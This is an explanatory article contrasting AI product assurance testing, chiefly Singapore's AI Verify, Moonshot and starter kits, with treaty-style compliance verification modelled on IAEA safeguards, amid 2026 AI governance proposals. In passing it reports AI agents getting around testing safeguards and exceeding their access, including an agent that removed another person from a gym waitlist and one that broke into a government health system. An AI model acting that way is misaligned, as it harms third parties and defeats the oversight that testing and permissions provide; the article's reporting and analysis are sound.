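# Product Assurance Testing and Treaty Compliance Verification for AI

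## Two kinds of checking and the AI agreements now proposed

Assurance testing means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) product against stated principles or requirements, so that its owner, its customers or a regulator can judge how far to trust it. Compliance verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement has kept its commitments, without relying on that party's word. Companies have bought and sold assurance testing for AI for several years. Compliance verification has a long history in arms control but almost none in AI. In the autumn of 2026, heads of government began to ask for it in AI, sometimes in the same documents where they asked for more testing.

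In an ordinary case of checking, a bank hires a testing firm before it launches a chatbot for its customers. The firm sends the chatbot several thousand questions and counts how often it invents a fee, reveals another customer's balance or gives worse help to people who write in broken English. In a second, hypothetical case, two rival states have promised each other not to train any AI model above a fixed limit, and one wants to know whether the other has kept the promise. No such treaty is in force.

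A model is the core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input such as a question to produce an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by running a program over a huge quantity of text, images or other data, and the program adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs improve. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether for the public or only inside the firm that built it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

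Compute means the chips and processing used for AI. Engineers measure the processing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, where a token is a word or part of one. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a treaty limit on training would probably be stated as a FLOP total like this one. The bank most likely rents a model from a developer instead of training one, and adds its own instructions and documents. The tester examines the whole system.

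### Where the bank and the rival states differ

The bank is having its own system tested. It pays the tester, provides access and can stop the work. Between the states, a rival asks for the check. The state being checked may want to withhold information even if it has complied, because an inspector who can see how much computing a country does, and where, also learns military and commercial secrets.

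The bank also chooses what the tester examines. It hands over the chatbot it plans to launch, and the tester has little reason to suspect that the bank is hiding a worse one. A state, however, could present a modest model for examination and train the forbidden one at an undisclosed site. A verifier therefore has to find out which models exist before measuring how any of them behaves. It also has to establish model authenticity, the property that the model tested is the one that the agreement covers or that is deployed.

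Failure also means something different in the two cases. The bank decides how much error it will accept, and a rate of 2% may be tolerable for questions about opening hours but unacceptable for mortgage terms. The treaty parties have agreed on a limit, and a model breaches the treaty if it was trained above that limit, however accurate or polite it is. An excellent test report may therefore carry no information about compliance. The examiner's mistakes also have different consequences, since a false alarm would delay the bank by a week but could bring down an agreement between rivals.

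The incentives to cheat also differ. A bank that rigs its own test mostly fools itself, since its customers will find the faults after launch, although it has somewhat more to gain if a regulator or a large client has demanded the report. A state that secretly exceeds the limit gains the advantage its rival gave up, and it can use an intelligence service to hide the violation.

Finally, the bank itself acts on the test result. It fixes the chatbot, postpones it or launches it anyway, and it wants a diagnosis from the tester that its engineers can use. A finding that a state has breached a treaty goes to other governments, which must decide whether to protest, impose sanctions or abandon their own restraint. They need evidence that persuades people who distrust one another, preferably without revealing how it was obtained.

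Many real arrangements fall between these two cases. When a law requires a developer to submit a model for testing before release, the developer is no longer volunteering, and a bad result may cost it a lot of money. It then has some of the same motives as the cheating state, but the tester may still be using a procedure designed for a willing participant like the bank.

Singapore has a stake in both kinds of checking. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital industry, developed AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up in 2023, maintains the testing tools with member companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, researches how to test advanced models and works with similar institutes abroad.

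### The September Call

A duty is verifiable if someone could describe in advance the evidence that would show it had been broken. By that measure, the proposals of autumn 2026 contain little to verify. None of them contains a government's promise to limit a training run. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November took on a few duties that an outsider could check, all about openness and safety practice. The other proposals concern testing, communication, or institutions that do not exist yet.

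Finland and Norway led the earliest of these efforts, on the sidelines of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on 21 September. One reason the signatories gave for the call was that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

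The signatories call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because none of the signatories commits to passing a law that would require testing. They also ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.

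Verification comes up only once, in the last of the three requests, where the wording is much more tentative. The signatories ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They do not specify what the institution would verify. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, so the thresholds are not agreed limits. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described the Call as a demand for binding international oversight by governments, which is stronger than the text. The word "binding" does not appear in it. A government that signed the Call and then did nothing could not be found in breach of it, though it might be embarrassed.

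Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries are on the launch list: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The text stayed open for endorsement, and 22 countries had endorsed it by late October, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The United States and China, where nearly all developers of frontier models are based, are not on the launch list. France, Japan and the United Kingdom are also absent, though all three signed in Paris seven weeks later.

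### Singapore's proposals

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the General Assembly on 26 September. He said states must explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI ...". Headlines, including CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026), presented the convention as Singapore's proposal, but the minister had only named it as an option to explore.

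A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the exact obligations to later agreements. The 1992 climate convention, the usual model, required its parties to report their emissions but set no binding emission targets for individual countries. Those targets came five years later with the Kyoto Protocol. If an AI convention followed this model, the first obligations that could be verified would probably be reporting requirements, and limits on training or deployment would come later or not at all.

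Balakrishnan argued that it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. Garekar reported that he wanted instead rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also wanted every state to have a meaningful stake in the arrangement, whether or not it has advanced models. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as precedents for the institution, describing both as bodies that set common technical standards. The two precedents are quite different, because the IAEA also sends inspectors to check what states have told it.

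At an event held by the Singaporean bank DBS on 12 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements step by step, as Zaidi (2026) reported in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*. Such an auditor could do either of the jobs described above. If developers choose which models to submit and receive a report, the watchdog is a testing firm. If it can pick the model, demand entry and report to governments that a developer has hidden something, it is a verifier. A treaty or national laws would have to grant it those powers.

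Wong's other proposal is smaller and more definite. On 28 October, at an online meeting of the Call's signatories hosted by Norway and Finland, he suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. He pointed out that information about the safety of frontier models comes mainly from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures. Many of these cases cause no harm and fall outside existing reporting rules. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and the information to share, exchange it securely, and see what works "before considering a wider framework", as AsiaOne quoted him.

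The pilot would be voluntary, so a country that kept an incident to itself would break no promise. But if the pilot helps governments agree on what counts as an incident, they could then promise to report every case within a set time. A customer, an employee or a foreign researcher who knew of an unreported case would have evidence of a breach. Showing that no case has been left out would be much harder than checking that a submitted report is true.

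### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a longer text in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), while the Élysée, the French presidency, calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Singapore, the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

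Because companies are signatories, they can make promises about their own conduct that no government could make for them. The developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for shared material, which might include test protocols and results. Governments commit to offering confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

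An outsider could check several of these, including whether a government offers such a channel and whether evaluation findings are public and in the standard format, although each signatory decides what counts as sensitive. To check a shutdown mechanism, someone would have to watch a demonstration and would also want to know whether the mechanism covers models that the firm runs only for itself. The signatories gave nobody the right to ask for that. Disclosure of known risks has the same weakness as incident reporting, because readers can see what a company published but not what it withheld.

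The promise on independent evaluation is the closest to assurance testing, but it is loosely worded. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could turn an evaluator away and still claim to have kept the promise. The signatories also undertake to ensure strict compliance with safety standards, but each country's own authorities establish or recognise those standards and oversee compliance with them. A country with undemanding standards would find compliance easy, and other signatories would have no agreed way to investigate it.

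The preamble lists verification among the areas where the signatories see an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results". The three sets of commitments that follow provide for no inspectors, deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks effective enforcement. That seems fair of the Declaration as an agreement between states, but it is a little harsh on the company promises, some of which are specific enough for a journalist or a customer to hold the firm to them.

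### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China stayed out of both texts, but Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When they met again in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

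Each government published its own wording, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference in names matters little for this channel, but in a treaty with limits, a disagreement over which systems a term covers could decide whether a breach had occurred.

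On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would concern assurance testing and would not require either country to let the other test anything. Bessent wanted the channel to let each government quickly alert the other when one of its own models causes a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

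Both governments can verify that the channel exists by using it, but neither can show that the other failed to use it when it should have, because they have published no definition of a serious incident and no duty to report one. Silence could mean that nothing has happened, that nobody noticed, or that somebody decided not to call. The channel may still be worth having, since a quick explanation can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

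The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump's position makes American support for the institution in the September Call unlikely for now. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

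This pledge comes closest to a mutual restraint of any of the proposals, but it would be very hard to verify. The two sides would have to agree on which actions are major and on how much a person must do to count as involved. Even then, an outside observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision or merely pressed a key when a machine recommended it. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

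## What product assurance testing checks and what its results mean

The September Call, the Paris Declaration and the talks between Washington and Beijing all involve more testing of AI models. Singapore has run a public programme of such testing since 2022. These tests measure how a system behaves and often record how its owner manages it. In Singapore's programme, the owner usually decides whether the results are good enough. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation supply the questions, the software and the report format, but they don't set a general pass mark.

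### AI Verify, from principle to report

IMDA and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission launched a trial version of AI Verify in May 2022. It combines process checks, which review documents showing that an organisation followed a stated practice, with technical tests, which measure how an AI system behaves.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* starts from 11 principles. For each principle, it lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, the processes, or steps, for achieving each outcome, and the evidence that would show the organisation took those steps. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that users and other affected people can easily find out what the system is for and what its limits and risks are. To achieve this, the organisation writes an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the policy document is the evidence. The framework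 has 106 such checks, spread unevenly over the principles.

| Principle | Process checks | Technical test in the first toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | 10 | No |
| Safety | 17 | No |
| Security | 14 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | No |
| Accountability | 14 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No |
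| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | No |

The first toolkit had technical tests for only three principles, explainability, robustness and fairness, and they worked on models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. An explainability test estimates how much each input contributed to an output, so a lender might learn that an applicant's short job history counted for more than a low income. A robustness test feeds the model unexpected inputs and measures whether it still performs as it should. A fairness test compares the model's outputs with the correct answers for each group of people the owner names. Most of these methods were already familiar to engineers. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an explainer from a think tank, lists the open-source libraries that IMDA packaged together, such as SHAP for explainability and Fairlearn for fairness. The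 toolkit also includes a decision tree to help users choose among the many measures of fairness, which can give conflicting results.

A company downloads the software and runs it on its own computers. According to OECD's *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, the model and the data never leave the company, which keeps full control of both. IMDA does not need to see either. An outside auditor can also use the framework, but only with the owner's permission.

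The software then generates a report for developers, managers and business partners. The report contains the technical test results and, for the process checks, lists whether each document exists, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A policy would therefore count as present even if no employee followed it, unless an auditor also asked how staff apply it.

The AI Verify Foundation leaflet *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* states that the toolkit does not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". The official launch release, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), adds that a tested system may still carry risks or biases and may not be completely safe. IMDA planned to collect thresholds for particular uses as experience grew, and in the meantime companies would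 choose their own benchmarks and show that their systems met them.

With AI Verify, a system's owner makes a claim about the system and tests it with standard tools, so despite its name, AI Verify is not compliance verification. It is still useful, because a claim with a measurement attached is easier to challenge than a page about responsible AI on a company's website.

### Chatbots

The 2022 toolkit could not test generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. A loan model gives one of two answers, so software can compare each with the correct one. This is harder with a chatbot, which can word both correct and incorrect answers in many ways. The foundation extended the AI Verify checklist to generative AI in May 2025. For technical tests, it offers a separate open-source toolkit called Project Moonshot.

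To use Moonshot, a tester connects it to an application, picks a ready-made set of prompts, chooses how many to send and starts the run. A second language model then judges the answers. In the example in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the prompts try to make an application disclose private data, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the application's final score becomes an A on a scale from A to E.

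Such a grade covers only the prompts the tester sent. Suppose a chatbot would reveal private data in one of every 200 exchanges like those in the test. A run of 100 prompts would have a 61% chance of finding no leak, while a run of 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of finding none. Readers of the report therefore need to know the number of prompts as well as the grade.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance on what to test and how. An organisation follows three steps: it identifies the relevant risks and sets thresholds for them, runs the tests, and assesses whether the results meet the thresholds. The kit covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts written to defeat the safeguards.

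The kit distinguishes output testing, which examines only the application's responses, from component testing, which examines its parts. If the bank's chatbot from the earlier example quotes the wrong fee, output testing reveals the error. Component testing can show whether the chatbot looked up an old price list or misread the current one, which the bank's engineers need to know before they can fix the problem. The kit also includes helpfulness tests, because a chatbot could avoid leaking information by refusing every question.

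IMDA describes the thresholds as "akin to the passing mark", but each organisation sets its own. IMDA rejects a universal baseline because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general customer service chatbot. That is sensible, but it means two firms can both report that they met their thresholds even if one firm's threshold was much lower.

For some risks, the kit recommends public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing applications. It recommends none for bias or data leakage because what counts as fair or sensitive depends heavily on how the application is used. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the guide to Moonshot's ready-made tests, lists only the four risks other than bias. A firm that wants to test for bias therefore has to design much of the test itself.

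### Agents

Besides answering questions, an AI agent can run programs, send messages or make payments, often with little supervision. IMDA released a second starter kit, for testing agents, on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and the logs, and keep monitoring and retesting the agent.

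The main addition is the logs, which are records that software keeps of each step an agent takes. A tester can read them to see how the agent reached its result. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave the example of an agent in Australia whose user asked it to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have called that a success.

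*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and what decisions it made. They also check whether it took unauthorised actions, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. Permissions give testers a fairly clear standard, because an agent either had permission to open a file or did not. However, the firm that deploys the agent writes the permissions, and an agent can stay within broad permissions more easily than narrow ones.

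IMDA consulted on the kit with government agencies and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation named the first five testing firms it had accredited.

### What the pilot found

Much of the guidance comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the foundation and IMDA began in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 16 of the applications were already live, seven of them for only limited groups of users. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outside users.

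The rules required testing by a third party that had neither built nor deployed the application. The testing had to be technical and cover the whole application, so reviewing documents or testing only the underlying model did not qualify. Each deployer said which risks mattered most to it, and the testers examined some of them. Inaccuracy came up in 15 of the 17 cases and unfair bias in five.

The tests varied widely. Softserve used historical records to test a tool that summarises medical reports for Changi General Hospital. Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property. Resaro introduced missing values and wrong numbers into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant to see how well it handled them. Testers of Changi Airport's virtual assistant counted how often it refused questions it should have answered.

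Almost nobody had suitable test data at the start. Most deployers had few historical records, so testers often used another AI model to generate realistic questions. Standard benchmarks were little help except for general problems such as offensive content. Testers often needed to examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. In most cases they used language models to score the answers, since people could not read them all, but they needed human experts to check that the scores were sensible.

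These findings are about the testing itself. IMDA and the foundation "sought no access to the actual results", so the report does not show how good the 17 applications were or whether any of them failed. Not seeking the results probably made it easier to recruit companies and to get them to talk about their difficulties.

The foundation and IMDA followed the pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a continuing programme that brings deployers and testers together. The sandbox's work fed into the agent kit. IMDA has also supported individual tests outside the pilot. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, by the testing firm Resaro, describes one with Singapore Airlines, whose search assistant looks up documents before it answers. The partners published their method so that testers of similar assistants could reuse it.

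### A worked example: the loan model

A hypothetical lender wants to know whether its loan model treats two groups of applicants alike. It runs the model on 500 past applications from each group. The model approves 300 applicants in group A, or 60%, and 240 in group B, or 48%. The gap is 12 percentage points, and the ratio of the approval rates, known as the impact ratio, is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80. In the pilot, the tester of a tool for screening job candidates used impact ratios to compare candidates by sex and race.

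Another 1,000 applications would have given a slightly different gap. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 6 points either side, so the interval runs from 6 to 18 points. If the lender repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true gap.

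Suppose a bank considering the model reads these results. It can be fairly sure that the model approves group A more often than group B among applicants like these, because the interval is well above zero. It cannot be sure how large the difference is, and a gap of 6 points might lead to a different decision about whether to buy than a gap of 18.

The ratio is even harder to act on. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a hiring selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. A ratio of 0.80 is exactly at that threshold, and one fewer approval in group B would put the model below it. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.71 to 0.90, so the sample is too small to show whether the model's true ratio is above or below the threshold. AI Verify sets no such threshold, so its report would give the numbers without a pass or fail result.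 The same report could show that the lender had completed all six process checks on fairness.

The approval rates also do not show whether the model is unfair, which depends partly on who would have repaid. Assume for simplicity that the model approves only people who would repay. If 350 applicants in group A and 280 in group B would have repaid, the model approved 86% of those applicants in each group, and the lender could reasonably call that equal treatment. If 350 in each group would have repaid, the same approval rates mean that the model approved 86% of those applicants in group A but only 69% in group B.

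The lender may not be able to tell which case is real. It knows whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. A fairness test that compares outputs with correct answers therefore needs someone to estimate whether those people would have repaid. Even a good estimate would not settle whether group B's lower repayment, if it exists, reflects an earlier injustice that the lender ought not to repeat.

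The interval also accounts only for chance, but next year's applicants may differ from last year's, or the lender may have left out a branch where the gap was wider. The model might treat older women in group B much worse than everyone else, which a comparison of two large groups would hide. The bank also has only the lender's word that the model in the report is the one for sale.

### Should testing stay voluntary?

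Singapore's government presents voluntary testing as a way to help AI spread. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports a September argument by Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information. Teo argued that thousands of standards and regulations keep air passengers safe, and that without them nobody would board and civil aviation would never have grown. Teo wants Singapore to build safeguards for AI alongside its adoption. The comparison is a little awkward for a voluntary programme, because airlines must follow safety rules, and Teo said that AI would need similar arrangements in time.

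A better argument for voluntary testing, at least for now, is that the methods are immature. A compulsory test needs a fixed procedure and a pass mark, and the pilot showed that experienced firms were still working out what data to use and how far to trust a language model as a judge. A government that wrote those choices into law in 2025 might have locked in a poor test. It would also have had more trouble learning from companies, because they are more likely to discuss a failure with someone who cannot fine them.

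Singapore is also small, and the Future of Privacy Forum described it as more of a "price-taker" than a price-setter in AI rules. If a small country imposed demanding tests that larger markets did not, some companies might take their products and investment elsewhere. Singapore can influence practice abroad without compelling anyone by linking its framework to international standards and offering the tools for free.

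Testing can also help businesses trust each other. Customers can compare suppliers more easily using test reports in a common format than using brochures. Resaro points out that an outside tester may also find risks that the developer overlooked. A large buyer can write a particular test and threshold into its contract, which makes the test much less voluntary for that supplier.

The main objection is that firms choose what to test and what to publish. The lender can decide whether to test the loan model, which groups to compare, which measure of fairness to use and what gap to accept. It can then publish the comparison by age and withhold the comparison by sex. Its report may mislead readers even if every number is correct and no test was rigged.

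Economists argue that if customers know a firm could easily have published a result, they should treat its silence as bad news, so firms with decent results will publish to avoid suspicion. This works fairly well for figures such as a car's fuel consumption, which buyers know to expect, but poorly for AI, because customers often do not know which tests a firm ran and may be unable to compare different firms' measures. The person with the most at stake may also not be a customer. A rejected loan applicant, for example, did not choose the lender's model and will probably never see a report on it.

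The objection is weaker when companies use voluntary testing to improve products and methods. A company that finds and fixes a fault has improved its product even if it publishes nothing. But a voluntary programme is an unreliable source of public information about the riskiest systems, because the firms with the worst results have the least reason to take part or publish. Wider use would improve that information only if the reports became comparable. The Future of Privacy Forum thought in 2023 that AI Verify would need greater recognition and adoption to succeed, and that this would depend partly on its cost and on whether companies could see its value.

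### Singapore's study of stronger safeguards

Singapore has no general law that requires AI testing. The law firm HSF Kramer lists no AI-specific legislation there, although parliament has passed an amendment that comes close, against manipulated images and recordings of election candidates. In 2026, members of parliament repeatedly asked whether the government would make any of its voluntary guidance compulsory.

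In February, Cai Yinzhou asked how the government would audit AI models against its own governance framework. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that testing standards were "still developing" and offered AI Verify as practical support. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework for agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI did not say what would, but said it would keep monitoring how different sectors used agents.

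MDDI gave its fullest answer on 7 July, in reply to Alex Yeo. It wrote that the need for regulation depends on how a firm deploys the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. For example, employers who use AI must still comply with the coming Workplace Fairness Act, and the financial regulator and the health ministry have guidelines for their own sectors. Such guidelines may start as advice, and regulators may use feedback from them to develop later rules. MDDI referred back to the July answer when Cai asked in August about compulsory requirements for high-consequence uses, and again in a reply on healthcare, children and personal data.

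The subject became more pressing after an experimental OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health system. *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Teo told parliament in a written reply on 6 October that Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in the same ministry, said that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its rules for agents and would keep reviewing whether to update its incident reporting rules. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Elysia Tan, 2026) reports that he also said regulators already worked with operators of critical services on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not". Some operators may therefore already face binding requirements, even without a general AI law.

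The approach had changed little by 4 November. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told parliament that the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards before deciding whether agents needed a national registry, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, is working with banks and AI firms on a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keep records for audit. In their replies, the ministers gave no threshold above which testing would become compulsory, and no date for deciding on one. Singapore will chair ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, in 2027, and intends to promote common testing tools for agents across the region.

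## What it means to verify compliance with a treaty

A company that uses AI Verify chooses which system to test, which tests to run and what result is good enough, but a government that doubts a rival's promise cannot leave those choices to the rival. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that without verification, states can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from a deal but make none because each has reason to cheat. A deal is less dangerous to sign if each side can detect the other's cheating soon enough.

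Much of the experience of verifying treaties comes from nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every party except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### From a promise to a finding

Verification is a chain of six steps: obligation, declaration, monitoring, inspection, inference and judgement.

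A treaty obligation has to be specific enough for someone to recognise a breach. The NPT bans weapons, which inspectors may never see, so safeguards agreements concentrate on the material needed to make them. The model text for these agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), tasks inspectors with detecting the diversion of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". That last phrase lets inspectors report missing plutonium without having to find a bomb. AI agreements would similarly need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could be done.

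In a declaration, a state lists the facilities, activities or material that the agreement covers. Inspectors can then compare the list with what they see, and a state that wants to cheat has to lie in writing or leave something out.

Monitoring means collecting observations over time, for example with cameras, satellites or seals on containers. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence, which need no permission, from cooperative ones, in which the state under examination takes part. During an inspection, people go to a site, count and measure what is there, and compare it with the records.

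Inference is the step from evidence to a conclusion, and the conclusion should not go beyond the evidence. India, Israel and Pakistan have placed only particular items under safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the IAEA's conclusion that those items "remained in peaceful activities". All three countries are widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but the conclusion is still correct because their safeguards agreements do not cover the weapons programmes.

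Finally, someone with the authority to do so judges whether the state has met its obligation. In the nuclear system, that is the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states. Under the 1972 text, the Board may act without proof of a diversion once it concludes that inspectors cannot rule one out, so a state gains little by withholding information from them. The Board must also consider how much assurance the inspections provided and give the state every reasonable chance to supply more.

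Verification means comparing evidence of what a party did with what it promised, and judging whether it complied. Monitoring only collects the evidence, and a camera can run for years without anyone comparing its pictures with a promise. Transparency also differs from verification, because a company can publish its safety tests without having made any commitment that the tests bear on. Enforcement comes after the judgement, when other governments protest, impose sanctions or do nothing, so it can fail even when verification works perfectly.

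### What inspectors look for, and how soon

Under the 1972 text, the objectives of safeguards are the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The IAEA has defined both "significant" and "timely" numerically.

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Inspectors can therefore plan to detect losses of that size without having to trace every missing gram.

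Whether detection is timely depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An inspection every six months might be adequate for low-enriched uranium but would be nearly useless for the metal.

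Detection probability is the chance that the system detects a breach of a given size if one exists. The IAEA commonly aims for 20%, 50% or 90% when it decides how many items to check. These are planning levels for a single round of sampling, so even 20% can be reasonable if inspectors return often, because each round gives them another chance to detect a breach.

A declaration is correct if its statements are true, and complete if it includes everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed places and measuring what is there. Completeness is much harder to test, because inspectors have to look for undeclared items that may not exist, in places the declaration doesn't list.

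### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne, who served on the agency's special team for Iraq, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, wrote in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq ran a secret weapons programme undetected for a decade and did much of the work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

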